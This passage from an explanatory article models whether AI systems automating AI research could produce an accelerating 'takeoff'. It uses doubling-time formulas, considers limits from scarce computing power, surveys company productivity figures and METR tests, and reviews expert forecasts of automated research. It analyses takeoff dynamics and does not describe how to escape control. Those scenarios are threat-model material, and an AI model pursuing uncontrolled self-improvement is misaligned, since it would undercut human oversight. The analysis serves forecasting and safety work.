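Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so R is proportional to S. Replacing R with S in the formula and dividing by S gives the growth rate:

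growth rate of S = S^λ · S^(1−β) / S = S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller. The table shows both cases when β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate is proportional to | S^0.1 | S^−0.1 |
| Second doubling | 0.93 years | 1.07 years |
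| Tenth doubling | 0.54 years | 1.87 years |
| All ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

With λ at 0.6, the doublings shorten quickly enough that infinitely many would fit into about 15 years, which is impossible for any real system. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that such growth will meet limits well before then and level off in an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows where the limits are.

Even if AI research speeds itself up, the takeoff may be slow. In the table's accelerating case, a thousandfold improvement takes more than seven years. A fast takeoff would require either a much shorter first doubling or a λ much larger than β. If the first doubling took only a month, the same ten doublings would take seven and a half months. If λ were 1 and β were 0.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than two and a half years, even if the first took a year.

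The table also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that feedback must either die out or run away. The two cases end very differently, but their second doublings differ by less than two months, and an observer would need years of good data to tell which one was happening.

### How limited computing power slows the loop

AI researchers need chips as well as working time, because they have to test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

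Suppose that research effort combines AI labour, which grows with S, and computing power for experiments, E, so that

R = S^a · E^(1−a)

If E stays fixed, the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(aλ−β). By one estimate, researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of developing a model. If we use that share for a, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the exponent is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Each doubling then takes 23 per cent longer than the last, even though λ is larger than β. Growth would speed up only if a were above 0.83.

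That calculation assumes that AI labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, the shortage would slow a takeoff more, because extra researchers would only wait for chips. If AI systems can learn as much from smaller or better-designed experiments, the shortage would slow it less. Cunningham and colleagues mention one attempt to measure this from companies' past choices, but its results were inconclusive.

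Some software improvements also help only in large training runs. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better software helps only until its level matches the amount of computing power used in training. A company with 100 units of computing power would gain from raising its software from level 10 to level 100, but going on to 1,000 would add nothing until it bought more chips.

AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose two necessary steps each take 50 hours. If AI makes one of them ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 55. Making the same step ten times faster again only cuts the total to 50.5 hours. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models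 run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

In reality, the world's supply of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and better AI brings in money to buy more. This creates another feedback loop, but a slower one, because companies have to build factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition can also stop construction, and in the United States it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

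### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three numbers, and the result has to be more than 1:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better software on AI

The return to research is λ divided by β. They set it at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure how good the AI is with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where past data suggest that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, research productivity would have to double for every 4.5 points, or rise by about 15 per cent for each point.

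Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's technical staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, each doubling of software efficiency would raise research productivity by about 48 per cent, but the loop requires 100 per cent.

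The calculation depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a separate survey by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 per cent a point over the same 16 points. But one recent estimate puts the growth in software efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would roughly halve the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough.

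The effect is probably also growing, since each new model seems to help researchers more than the last. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's co-authors, calls the estimate "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is more useful for showing what companies need to measure than for predicting a takeoff.

Most of the published evidence comes from the companies that build the models, as the next table shows. Cunningham and colleagues collected all these figures except the share of work that Claude "leads", which Anthropic published in September 2026 in an index of how far it has automated its research.

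| What changed | Result | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of Anthropic's technical staff when using Claude | about 4 times | staff, estimating their own gains |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, from 2024 to mid-2026 | up about 8 times | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers | 64%, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
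| Share of Anthropic's AI research work that Claude "leads" | from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models | up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |

These figures all point in the same direction, but they are weak evidence of how strong the loop is. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, particularly if AI writes longer programs than a person would. A company might use 100 times as much computing power on coding models and get much less than 100 times the benefit. People also misjudge their own gains. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI but believed it had made them faster.

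Anthropic uses "leads" to describe work that Claude does under human supervision, so people were still involved in the 26 per cent. That share rose from under 1 per cent in six months, which is still striking. But Claude may have taken over the easiest work first, and the rest could be harder to automate.

Outside tests have been less impressive. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they suggest that the agents could carry out known methods and struggled to produce a new finding that specialists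 would accept, which a loop depends on.

METR's test on the NanoGPT contest supports the same conclusion. By METR's uncertain estimate, people had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. The test was demanding because people had already set 78 records, but companies have also spent years improving their own training methods.

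### Forecasts of automated research

Automating AI research would not necessarily cause a fast takeoff, though people often treat a forecast of one as a forecast of the other. According to METR's note, some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for full automation or for growth that keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues separate these meanings. AI systems could do all the research and still progress more and more slowly, if λ is smaller than β or chips are scarce. Progress could also accelerate while people still did part of the work.

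Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. He later contributed to a September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper mentions some tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Neither forecast covers how fast AI would improve afterwards.

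In a 2025 survey, METR asked how likely it was that growth in effective computing power, which rises with more chips and better software, would become three times as fast by 2029. The typical expert said 20 per cent, and the typical superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting world events, said 8 per cent. They answered before most of the 2026 evidence appeared, so their estimates might well be higher now.

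The loop could also be fast in some fields and slow in others. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress might accelerate on tasks that computers can check, such as programming, mathematics and making training more efficient, while being slower on work that is harder to judge. Progress in medicine, law and management could lag far behind AI research if general ability is mostly a sum of separate skills. If general ability comes mostly from one method, the acceleration would soon reach those fields too.
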